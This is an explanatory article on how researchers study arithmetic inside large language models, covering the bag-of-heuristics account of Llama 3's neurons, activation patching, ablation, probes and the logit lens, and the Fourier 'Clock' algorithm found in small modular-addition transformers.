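# Bag-of-heuristics accounts of arithmetic in large language models

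## How researchers study a sum inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. These models can do short sums, although no programmer has written the rules of arithmetic into them. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, completes the prompt "226 - 68 =" with 158 in one pass through its 32 layers, without writing down any intermediate steps. Researchers disagree about what happens in that pass. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) proposes the bag-of-heuristics account, in which many small units inside the model each follow a simple and only partly reliable rule about numbers, and their contributions add up to the right answer. Other researchers hold that the model runs a single algorithm on numbers represented as points on circles, or that it works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer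 separately.

The dispute belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number it computes on the way to 158, but the numbers are hard to interpret because they have no labels.

### From four tokens to an answer

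A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Llama 3 has a token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so the prompt becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The token for 226 is a single vocabulary entry that contains no information about 226 coming after 225 or ending in 6, so the model has to learn such facts in training.

At each of the four positions, the model starts with a vector, a long list of numbers it has learned for the token there. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so x becomes x + f(x). The running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, researchers can ask how much any one component contributed.

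A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. The sum depends on this because the model predicts the next token from the last position, the equals sign, which itself carries no information about 226 or 68. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, that bring this information to the last position for all four basic operations. One in layer 2 copies from the operator, one in layer 15 from the second number and one in layer 16 from the first. The MLP then works on each position separately, so an MLP can combine 226 with 68 only after information about both numbers has reached the same position.

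After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to the logit of "158" multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The model can therefore answer 158 without representing it as a quantity, as long as the token "158" has a higher logit than "157", "148" and every other token.

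### What a neuron takes in and what it adds

An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

$$h_{out} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of neuron n, which depends on the input, and $v_n$ is its value vector, which is fixed after training. So a neuron can only add more or less of the same vector. If $u_{158}$ is the vector the model uses to score the token 158, the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit is $a_n (v_n \cdot u_{158})$, ignoring a rescaling step before the logits. A neuron also has indirect effects, because later layers process what it adds.

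In a simple MLP, the activation measures how well the input matches another fixed vector, the key. Researchers therefore usually interpret the key as determining which inputs a neuron fires for and the value as determining what it writes. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. In Llama 3, the activation is instead the product of two matches, one of which acts as a gate, but each neuron still adds a multiple of one value vector.

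Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) developed this reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value vector promoted most matched the word that followed its strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, thousands of times the chance rate. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero. A clear firing pattern therefore doesn't guarantee that the value vector corresponds to an answer. The strongest passages also don't show what a neuron does when it fires weakly.

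They also found that in at least 68% of cases, a layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. This bears directly on arithmetic because many small contributions can add up to a prediction that none of them would produce alone.

### Patching and ablation

A neuron's key and value suggest what it is for. To test the suggestion, researchers change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a second, randomly chosen sum with a different answer, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored its activations. They then ran "226 - 68 =", overwrote a single attention head or MLP layer at one position with the stored activation, and measured how far the probabilities of 158 and 38 moved:

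$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

P is a probability before the patch and P* is the same probability after it. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158, the right answer, from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises that of 38, a wrong answer, from 0.001 to 0.002. The term for 38 is 1 and the term for 158 is 0.5, so the effect is 0.75. The wrong answer's rise of 0.001 counts for more than the right answer's fall of 0.3, which is odd for a measure of importance. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the calculation with logits and found that the same components ranked highest.

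Patching from another sum into "226 - 68 =" shows which components the model needs to keep its answer, while patching in the other direction shows which ones are enough to restore 158. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why the results can differ. If a neuron fires only when two earlier components both carry the right information, breaking either one breaks the answer, but restoring just one does nothing. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking just one does nothing.

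A patch can only trace what differs between the two prompts. "226 - 68 =" and "226 - 67 =" share a first number and an operator, so patching between them will miss the parts of the model that handle 226 or the minus sign. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt the researchers tried. Some models also contain backup components that take over part of the work when a researcher disables the usual ones. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If neurons that promote the same answers compensate for each other, patching them one at a time will understate what each does. Zhang and Nanda (2023) add in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of measure and of corrupted prompt can change the findings.

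Even a large and stable effect does not prove that a component computes anything. The head that copies 226 to the last position strongly affects the answer but does no subtraction. *Weight Patching* (2026) argues more generally that the importance of an activation does not establish that the module's own parameters implement the ability.

Ablation switches a component off. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, since a neuron whose activation normally stays near 5 is in an abnormal state at 0. Mean ablation partly avoids this problem, but it preserves whatever the component does on every prompt alike, so it detects only the effects that vary between prompts. For example, if a neuron raises the logits of all numbers equally whenever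 the prompt is a sum, setting it to its average over many sums has the same effect, and mean ablation will make the neuron look useless.

Researchers rely on ablation to check a circuit, the subset of components that does the work for a given task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues compute as

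$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. The formula compares NL when only the circuit c is intact with NL in the whole model M and in a model with every component ablated. If these values are 0.94, 1 and 0.4, faithfulness is (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.9.

NL falls below 1 only when some other token ranks above the correct one, so in this example the circuit alone would give a wrong answer. A score of 0.9 does not mean that the circuit gets nine sums in ten right, and researchers have to count correct answers separately to measure accuracy.

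Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a well-known circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. The circuit scored lower when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other prompts than when they were replaced with averages, and the number of prompts averaged also affected the score. In arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ablate both attention heads and neurons outside the circuit. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) apply nearly the same formula in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, but they leave all attention heads and all layers before the 16th untouched when they test a set of neurons, so their scores concern only the later MLP layers. Even a high faithfulness score doesn't show how a circuit computes a sum, since a circuit that looks up stored sums could score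 as well as one that runs an algorithm.

### Probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to choose among 1,000 possible answers, then tested it on sums left out of training. The probes recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from about layer 16. Naganna and colleagues count the answer as present once a probe gets more than half of the test sums right. They put the onset in the same model at layer 19, so the exact layer evidently depends on the set-up.

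A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract 158 from the residual stream, but not that the model uses this information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, because researchers train the probe separately from the model and its success establishes only a correlation. The probe may also have learned the task by itself. To check for this, researchers can train it on randomised labels, which it can only master by memorising. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

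The logit lens needs no training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the model's final step to a vector from the middle of the network to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. It also works on a single neuron's value vector. For one neuron in a late layer of Llama 3 8B, the top numbers are 254, 255, 253 and 256, which makes the neuron's role easy to guess.

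The logit lens works only to the extent that the middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two families of models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A neuron whose output is used by later layers may also look like noise through the lens, even if it is essential to the sum. Like a probe, the lens reads the model's activations without changing them, so it cannot show what causes the model's answer.

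*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for combining such methods. The evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Memorised sums, an algorithm or partial rules

The simplest explanation for a model answering "226 - 68" with 158 is that it has memorised the answer. Training text contains many worked sums, and a model can store their answers as it stores the capitals of countries. But it has to store each answer separately, and for whole numbers from 0 to 300 there are 90,601 additions alone. If a sum never appeared in training, a model relying on memory could only guess, perhaps by giving the answer to a similar sum.

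A general algorithm is a procedure whose steps give the right answer for every pair of numbers in its range. Column subtraction is one example. For 226 − 68, it takes 8 from 16 to leave 8 and, after the borrow, 6 from 11 to leave 5, which gives 158. A model might also use a general algorithm that no school teaches. In either case, it would do as well on new sums as on familiar ones, and its mistakes would come from a faulty step. A model that dropped the first borrow would answer 168, and would make the same mistake on other sums that need a borrow.

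Partial rules lie between the two. One rule might favour results between 150 and 180, another results that end in 8, and a third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each rule fits many numbers, but only 158 fits all three. Since the rules concern patterns rather than particular pairs of numbers, they also apply to sums the model has never seen. The model would often get these right, but not reliably, because a rule may fail to fire when it should or add too little to the correct answer's logit. Its wrong answers should then tend to be numbers that fit most of the rules, such as 168, which fits two of the three.

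The categories overlap. Nikankin and colleagues describe the bag of heuristics as a combination of memorised rules, and a set of rules without gaps would answer every sum in its range correctly, just as an algorithm does. Correct answers alone could not distinguish the two, so the argument depends on evidence about internal mechanisms. The test on unseen sums is also difficult to carry out with a large model. Someone who trains a small network can hold back some of the sums, but Meta has not released Llama 3's training text, so researchers cannot safely assume that it lacks a particular subtraction of two small numbers.

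Most of the evidence concerns a narrow task in which the model applies one operation to two whole numbers and gives a single-token answer without writing out any working. Nikankin and colleagues use numbers from 0 to 300, exclude problems with negative answers, and keep only the whole part of a quotient. They study Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Naganna and colleagues add word problems and Python code, in Llama models of one to eight billion parameters, but keep the single-token answer. Both teams look for the mechanism using problems the model gets right, so their circuits mainly describe successful arithmetic. Longer numbers, and models that split numbers into smaller tokens, change the task because the model has to produce the answer over several tokens.

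## The case that models use many partial rules

In a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, Nikankin and colleagues argue that a language model does short sums with many partial rules, rather than with a general algorithm or by recalling stored answers. To support this, they have to show which neurons a sum depends on, what makes each one fire, and whether switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a sum makes the model get it wrong.

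### Where the answer first appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, had already narrowed down which part of the model produces the answer. They worked mainly with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" after two solved examples. They then replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output from another question. This had large effects in three places: the first MLP at the tokens for the two numbers, and attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20, both at the last position.

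A large effect around layer 20 could mean that the MLPs there write the answer, or only that they pass on information about the two numbers. To tell these apart, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the patching with pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component should still have an effect if it carries information about the numbers, which differ, but no effect if it carries only the answer, which is 32 in both cases.

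In GPT-J, the last-position MLPs in the second half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, summed on a logarithmic scale, when the answers differed, but only 4.4% when the answers matched. Their share fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B and from 36.1% to 7.5% in LLaMA 7B, although the LLaMA test covered only single-digit answers because that model splits numbers into digits. Attention had its largest effects in the same layers whether or not the answers matched, which suggests that it carries the operands rather than the result.

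These late MLPs matter much less for other questions. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt, such as how many of an item Paul has, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of. In Pythia 2.8B, the late MLPs' share on sums with three numbers rose from 13.5% to 24.7% after Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the model to about 40% accuracy.

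Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector in layer 19 of GPT-J by effect and compared the top 400 for different tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared half of their top entries. Sums and number look-up shared only 22% to 23%, and sums and facts shared about 10%, the overlap expected between two random rankings. But these entries are not neurons in the sense of the previous section, since a single neuron's value vector can change all 4,096 of them. They had found the layers that write the answer, but not how these layers compute 32 from 25 and 7.

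### An earlier bag of heuristics

The phrase "bag of heuristics" comes from 2024 research on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. To do this well, the model has to track who holds each square, and it seems to do so with many local rules. For example, one neuron fires when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It then shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards the opponent. The neuron does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, although a general rule of the game would apply there too.

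Nikankin and colleagues cite this as concurrent work and consider their finding more surprising. A large enough set of local rules can cover the legal moves on a small board. They argue that no single heuristic is likely to work for every possible result in arithmetic, yet language models rely on heuristics there too.

### The circuit for a short sum

Stolfo and colleagues had put solved examples in their prompts. Nikankin and colleagues left them out so that the circuit would not include components that only process examples. For each operator, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They used only problems that the model answers correctly, and these are a much less representative sample for some models than for others. The table gives each model's accuracy on numbers from 0 to 300, as Nikankin and colleagues measured it.

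| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of the two weaker models are misleadingly high because half of the division problems have 0 as the whole part of the quotient.

In Llama 3 8B, the circuit consists of all the MLP layers and a small number of attention heads. Its faithfulness averages 0.96 across the four operators. Addition, subtraction and division need only six heads each, with scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96. Multiplication needs 20 heads and still reaches only 0.90.

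The first MLP layer adds simple information to each number, and the general arithmetic heads then copy it to the last position. One neuron in this layer fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68, and a third for numbers near 17 or 170. About 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for the circuit to work.

Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether these heads copy information that came from other positions. They stopped earlier tokens from passing anything to the token that a head copies from, and the circuit worked as well as before. The vector copied from 68 therefore doesn't need to contain anything about 226, and the model can first combine the two numbers at the equals sign.

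Since linear probes recover the answer only from about layer 16 onwards, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the last 16 layers. They patched each neuron separately, ranked the neurons by their average effect, and set all but the strongest to their average activations. About 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%), or 3,200 in total for each operator, were enough for high faithfulness and correct answers. The three other models also needed only a small part of their middle and late MLP layers.

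The operators share many of these neurons. For an average pair of operators, the neurons that belong to both sets make up 54% of those that belong to either. If the sets are equal in size, two operators have about 70% of their neurons in common. Nikankin and colleagues state that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but the overlap implies that the true figure is at most about 30%. They still analyse the four operators separately because a neuron can follow different rules in addition and in subtraction.

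Because faithfulness can't show how these neurons compute a sum, the argument depends on what each of them does.

### Five kinds of rule

For each important neuron, Nikankin and colleagues mapped its activation at the equals sign, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. Many of the maps show recognisable patterns. If a neuron responds only to the first number, its map has bands parallel to the second number's axis. If it responds to the result of a subtraction, the bands are diagonal, because all subtractions with the result 158, such as 226 − 68 and 227 − 69, lie on one diagonal.

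By looking at such maps, they arrived at five types of heuristic. All the examples come from Llama 3 8B.

| Type | When the neuron fires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a certain interval | Subtraction results from 150 to 180 (layer 24) |
| Modulo | A number leaves a certain remainder | Products divisible by 13 (layer 30) |
| Digit pattern | A number has certain digits in certain places | Sums with 6 as the tens digit (layer 31) |
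| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | A number minus itself, which promotes 0 (layer 30) |
| Multi-result | The quotient is one of two to four unrelated values | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24) |

Range, modulo and digit-pattern rules can apply to the first number, the second number or the result. The ranges are 10, 30, 50 or 100 wide, except in division, where they are 2, 10 or 100 wide. The modulo rules cover remainders after division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. Nikankin and colleagues treat remainders after division by 10 or 100 as digit patterns, because they are the last digit or the last two digits. A digit pattern can also leave places open. For example, a pattern with 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place fits 102, 112 and so on up to 192.

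The neuron for multiples of 13 shows how precise a rule can be. Through the logit lens, the ten numbers that its value vector promotes most are all multiples of 13: 585, 936, 546, 637, 975, 455, 910, 819, 715 and 364. In multiplication, the neuron fires when either factor is divisible by 13, which guarantees that the product is too. The rule is exact but partial, because it doesn't distinguish 13 × 28 from 13 × 35.

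Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron a direct heuristic if it responds to both numbers and its value vector promotes answers that fit. An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers, and its value vector often contains information for later layers instead of candidate answers. For example, a neuron in layer 16 fires in additions where the first or second number is small, but the tokens it promotes most, including 922, 169, 322 and 258, have no apparent connection to small numbers or their sums.

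A neuron in layer 17 fires for additions in which both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and nine of its top ten tokens end in 2. These tokens can't be the answers, because the sum of two such numbers leaves a remainder of 4 and so ends in 4 or 9. The neuron more likely records something about the numbers being added, which later neurons can use.

Nikankin and colleagues describe the combination of heuristics as unordered. This fits the direct heuristics well, since their contributions to the residual stream simply add up. It fits the indirect ones less well, because later neurons depend on the information they supply. The account therefore allows some sequence in the calculation, as long as the model has no fixed series of steps that solves every arithmetic problem.

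The bag-of-heuristics account is also compatible with earlier evidence that language models add numbers using Fourier features, which repeat at a fixed interval. Nikankin and colleagues accept this evidence but regard the features as one part of a larger mechanism, because some heuristics use them and others use different kinds of information.

### How neurons get their labels

Looking at maps by eye would be slow and subjective for thousands of neurons, so Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching. For a rule H, they count the k sums that fit it. They then take the k sums that rank highest for neuron n and calculate how many of these fit the rule:

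$$\text{score}(n, H) = \frac{|\text{top-}k\text{ sums for } n \,\cap\, \text{sums that fit } H|}{k}$$

If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. For an indirect heuristic, the ranking depends only on how strongly the neuron fires. For a direct heuristic, each activation is multiplied by the logit that the neuron's value vector gives to the correct answer, so the neuron must both fire for the right sums and promote their answers.

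One rule is that the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Of the 45,451 subtractions of numbers from 0 to 300 whose result is not negative, 4,216 fit this rule. A neuron is labeled with the rule if at least 2,530 of its top 4,216 subtractions fit it. If the top subtractions were chosen at random, about 390 would fit, so the label is good evidence that the neuron responds to something close to this range.

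The same threshold is much weaker for a broad rule. About half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron with no preference would score about 0.5 on that rule, and a modest preference for even numbers would raise that to 0.6. A neuron also has many rules it could match. The modulo type alone has 249, because each of its 83 remainders can apply to either number or the result. A neuron can have several labels at once.

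With this method, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator received at least one label. Naganna and colleagues applied the same threshold to neurons shared by arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and code, and 94% to 100% of these received a label in every format for all operators except division. The five types therefore cover most of the important neurons, but these percentages don't measure how many unimportant neurons would also match one of the rules.

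Nikankin and colleagues had no correctly labelled neurons to check the threshold against, so they estimated the number of wrong labels by hand. They chose 0.6 as a compromise, since a lower value would produce more false matches and a higher one would miss more real ones. Even at 0.6, up to four in ten of a neuron's top sums can fall outside its rule, so a label describes only what the neuron tends to do.

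The remaining 9% amount to nearly 300 neurons per operator. These neurons affect the answer, but Nikankin and colleagues could not identify a pattern in their activation maps. The researchers suggest that the neurons might also belong to the bag of heuristics and implement rules that people do not easily recognise. This is possible, but the neurons are equally consistent with some other mechanism.

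### How the votes add up to 158

A simplified example, with invented numbers rather than measurements from Llama 3, shows how partial rules could produce an exact answer. Suppose only three rules apply to "226 - 68 =", and each adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits. The first rule boosts results from 150 to 180, which leaves 31 candidates. The second boosts results that end in 8, which leaves 158, 168 and 178. The third boosts results with 5 as the tens digit, which leaves only 158.

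| Candidate | Range 150–180 | Last digit 8 | Tens digit 5 | Total | Total without the tens rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 178 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 157 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 258 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The three rules all add to the logits rather than removing candidates one after another, and 158 has the highest logit because it is the only number that gets all three contributions. If the numbers from 0 to 999 start with equal logits and no other tokens are possible, 158 ends up with a probability of about 87%.

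If the tens rule doesn't fire, 158, 168 and 178 all have a total of 10. Each has a probability of about 26%, and the answer depends on small differences between them. If the tens rule fires weakly and adds 1 instead of 5, 158 is still the most likely answer, but its probability is only about 47%. A small mistaken contribution to 168 could then change the answer.

More rules would make the result more reliable. For instance, a fourth rule could add 5 to the score of every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Of 158, 168 and 178, only 158 does, so it would be clearly ahead again even without the tens rule. A model with many overlapping rules can therefore get a sum right even if some of its neurons fail. When Nikankin and colleagues compared sums that Llama 3 8B gets right and wrong, they attributed the mistakes mainly to weak contributions to the correct answer, not to a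 lack of matching rules.

The example doesn't explain how a neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 gets information about the last digit of 226 − 68 before the model has produced 158. The activation maps show that such neurons exist, but not how earlier layers make them fire for the right problems.

### Switching off the rules

If the labels describe what the neurons contribute, switching off the neurons for one rule should mainly affect the problems that fit it. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues took 100 correctly answered problems that fit each rule and 100 that didn't. They then set all neurons with that rule's label to zero and measured the model's accuracy on both groups. For the rule that the first number is even, "226 - 68 =" would be in the first group and "227 - 68 =" in the second.

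Accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. (The starting figure is puzzling, since it should be 100% if the model had answered all of the selected sums correctly.) For most rules, accuracy on the other sums fell by less. Nikankin and colleagues removed the same neurons in both cases, so the number of neurons removed can't explain the difference.

However, part of the difference follows from the labeling method. A neuron gets a label because it is most active on the sums that fit the rule, so setting it to zero changes its activation most on those sums and may barely change it on others. The experiment does show that these changes affect the final answer, which labels based on activations alone could not establish.

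After the average drop, about two thirds of the sums are still correct. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire for all the sums that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect the sums they miss. Each sum also fits several rules, so the remaining neurons can often still give the correct answer the highest score, as in the example with the remainder of 2. If each label marked an essential step in a single procedure, removing all the neurons for one label should cause more errors. The bag-of-heuristics account therefore predicts partial failure, though a procedure with backup components could also produce it.

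In the other knockout, Nikankin and colleagues took each sum the model answered correctly and listed the rules that should apply, using only the two numbers and the right answer. They switched off up to a set number of neurons, choosing those with the highest matching scores for those rules, and checked whether the model's answer changed. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that didn't fit the sum.

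Removing the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other important arithmetic neurons, so the drop was not simply the effect of losing a group of that size. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers used only the rules to predict which few neurons the model would need for a problem such as "226 - 68 =", without looking at how the model processed it.

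The result held in all four models. The effect was stronger in the two Llama models than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and Nikankin and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 70B has developed its heuristics further because of its size and more modern training. According to the table of accuracies, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J get few subtractions right, so the tests on them use an unusual selection of problems. This simpler factor may also contribute to the difference.

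Both knockouts test whether the neurons are necessary, but not whether the rules are a sufficient description of them. To test that, researchers could replace each neuron with an artificial one that fires exactly when its rule applies, and see whether the model still answers correctly. If the model failed, the neurons would have to contribute something their labels leave out, such as finer differences in how strongly they fire. The high faithfulness of the 200 neurons per layer doesn't answer this question, because the neurons keep their actual activations in that test.

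### The rules during training

A model might start with one way of doing arithmetic and later switch to another. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a change in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers have published copies from different points in its training. They studied copies taken every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest at which they found good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

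They first checked when the neurons in the final model had acquired their heuristic labels. Some already had their final label at step 23,000, and the proportion grew gradually over the rest of training.

The earlier copies also contained heuristic neurons that no longer had the same role at the end. To find out how much these mattered, Nikankin and colleagues measured each copy's faithfulness twice, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those that persisted to the end. On average, the persistent neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The others gradually lost their importance.

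Finally, they repeated the prompt-by-prompt knockout on each copy, using 50 correctly answered problems per operator. For each problem, they switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit it, and compared the result with switching off random heuristic neurons. Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in every copy, and with 25 per layer switched off, accuracy was always close to zero.

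If an early version of the model had relied on a separate algorithm, that version should have been able to answer some sums without these neurons. Nikankin and colleagues therefore consider another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely, as they write on the project's web page. But the test can only detect an algorithm that works independently of the labelled neurons. If the neurons are part of an algorithm, removing them would break it too.

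The choice of model also limits what the study can show. The finished Pythia-6.9B still gets most additions and subtractions wrong, so we can't infer from its gradual build-up of partial rules how a model that is good at arithmetic developed. And because the analysis begins at step 23,000, it doesn't cover when Pythia first learned to do sums.

### Limits of the account

Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the types of heuristic themselves. People tend to look for concepts they already have, such as ranges and last digits, while a model may divide numbers in other ways. The fixed list of rules also makes the labels approximate. For example, a neuron that fires when the second number lies between 105 and 205 gets the label for 100 to 200, because the list has no closer match.

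One neuron is labeled as responding to subtraction results divisible by 8, but the ten numbers that its value vector promotes most are all divisible by 16: 192, 384, 288, 576, 336, 672, 96, 224, 608 and 768. The label therefore seems to leave out part of the pattern. The neuron may fire for every multiple of 8 and still promote some of them more than others.

Because the analysis covers only problems that a model answered correctly, it doesn't show whether the model uses the same neurons when it fails. This restriction excludes few additions or subtractions for Llama 3 8B, but it excludes 96% of subtractions for Pythia-6.9B.

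Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that a model with one token per digit might do arithmetic differently. The digits that column subtraction needs would already be separate in its input, so it might learn the general procedure more easily than it would learn many rules about whole numbers.

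## The case from small models trained only on modular addition

The idea that a model might add numbers with one clean algorithm comes largely from toy models, which are small networks trained on a single narrow task so that researchers can analyse them completely. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock face. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 is 2. Several teams have worked out how such networks get their answers, and most of the networks they describe represent numbers as points on circles and add them by combining angles.

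### A late jump in accuracy

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. Each prompt consists of two numbers and an equals sign, and each number from 0 to 112 has its own token, much as in Llama 3. There are 12,769 possible prompts. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set), and tested it on the rest.

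The network soon answered every training prompt correctly but still did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen prompts rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. By then the network must have learned something close to a general procedure, and it was small enough for Nanda and colleagues to look for that procedure in its weights.

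### Adding numbers by adding angles

They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and later researchers named it the Clock algorithm. It places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The frequency k is the whole number of times the points go round the circle as a counts up to p. With w = 2πk/p, the coordinates of a are cos(wa) and sin(wa).

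The sum should lie at the angle w(a + b). Two school identities give its coordinates from those of a and b:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network then has to score every candidate answer c. It multiplies the coordinates of the sum by those of c and adds the products:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

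This reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of p, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The wrap-around therefore needs no separate step. The network does the same on several circles and adds up the results, so the logit for c is

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency k.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The table gives each candidate's score on the three possible circles, with equal weights.

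| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The answer 2 scores highest on any one circle, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.38. With all three circles, the lead grows to 3.5, because each wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

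The right answer's lead on a single circle is much smaller when p is 113. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The same candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the second circle nearly cancels the first. A candidate that is wrong by 16 would still be a close rival, because it scores 0.994 and 0.961 on these two circles, but it scores about −0.65 at frequency 52. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used all three of these frequencies, along with 41 and 42, of the 56 distinct frequencies available.

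### Evidence from weights and ablations

The periodic structure appears throughout the network. The embeddings, the vectors the network learned for the number tokens, consist almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. A sum of five cosines of the form above explains 95% of the variance in the logits across all pairs of numbers and all candidate answers.

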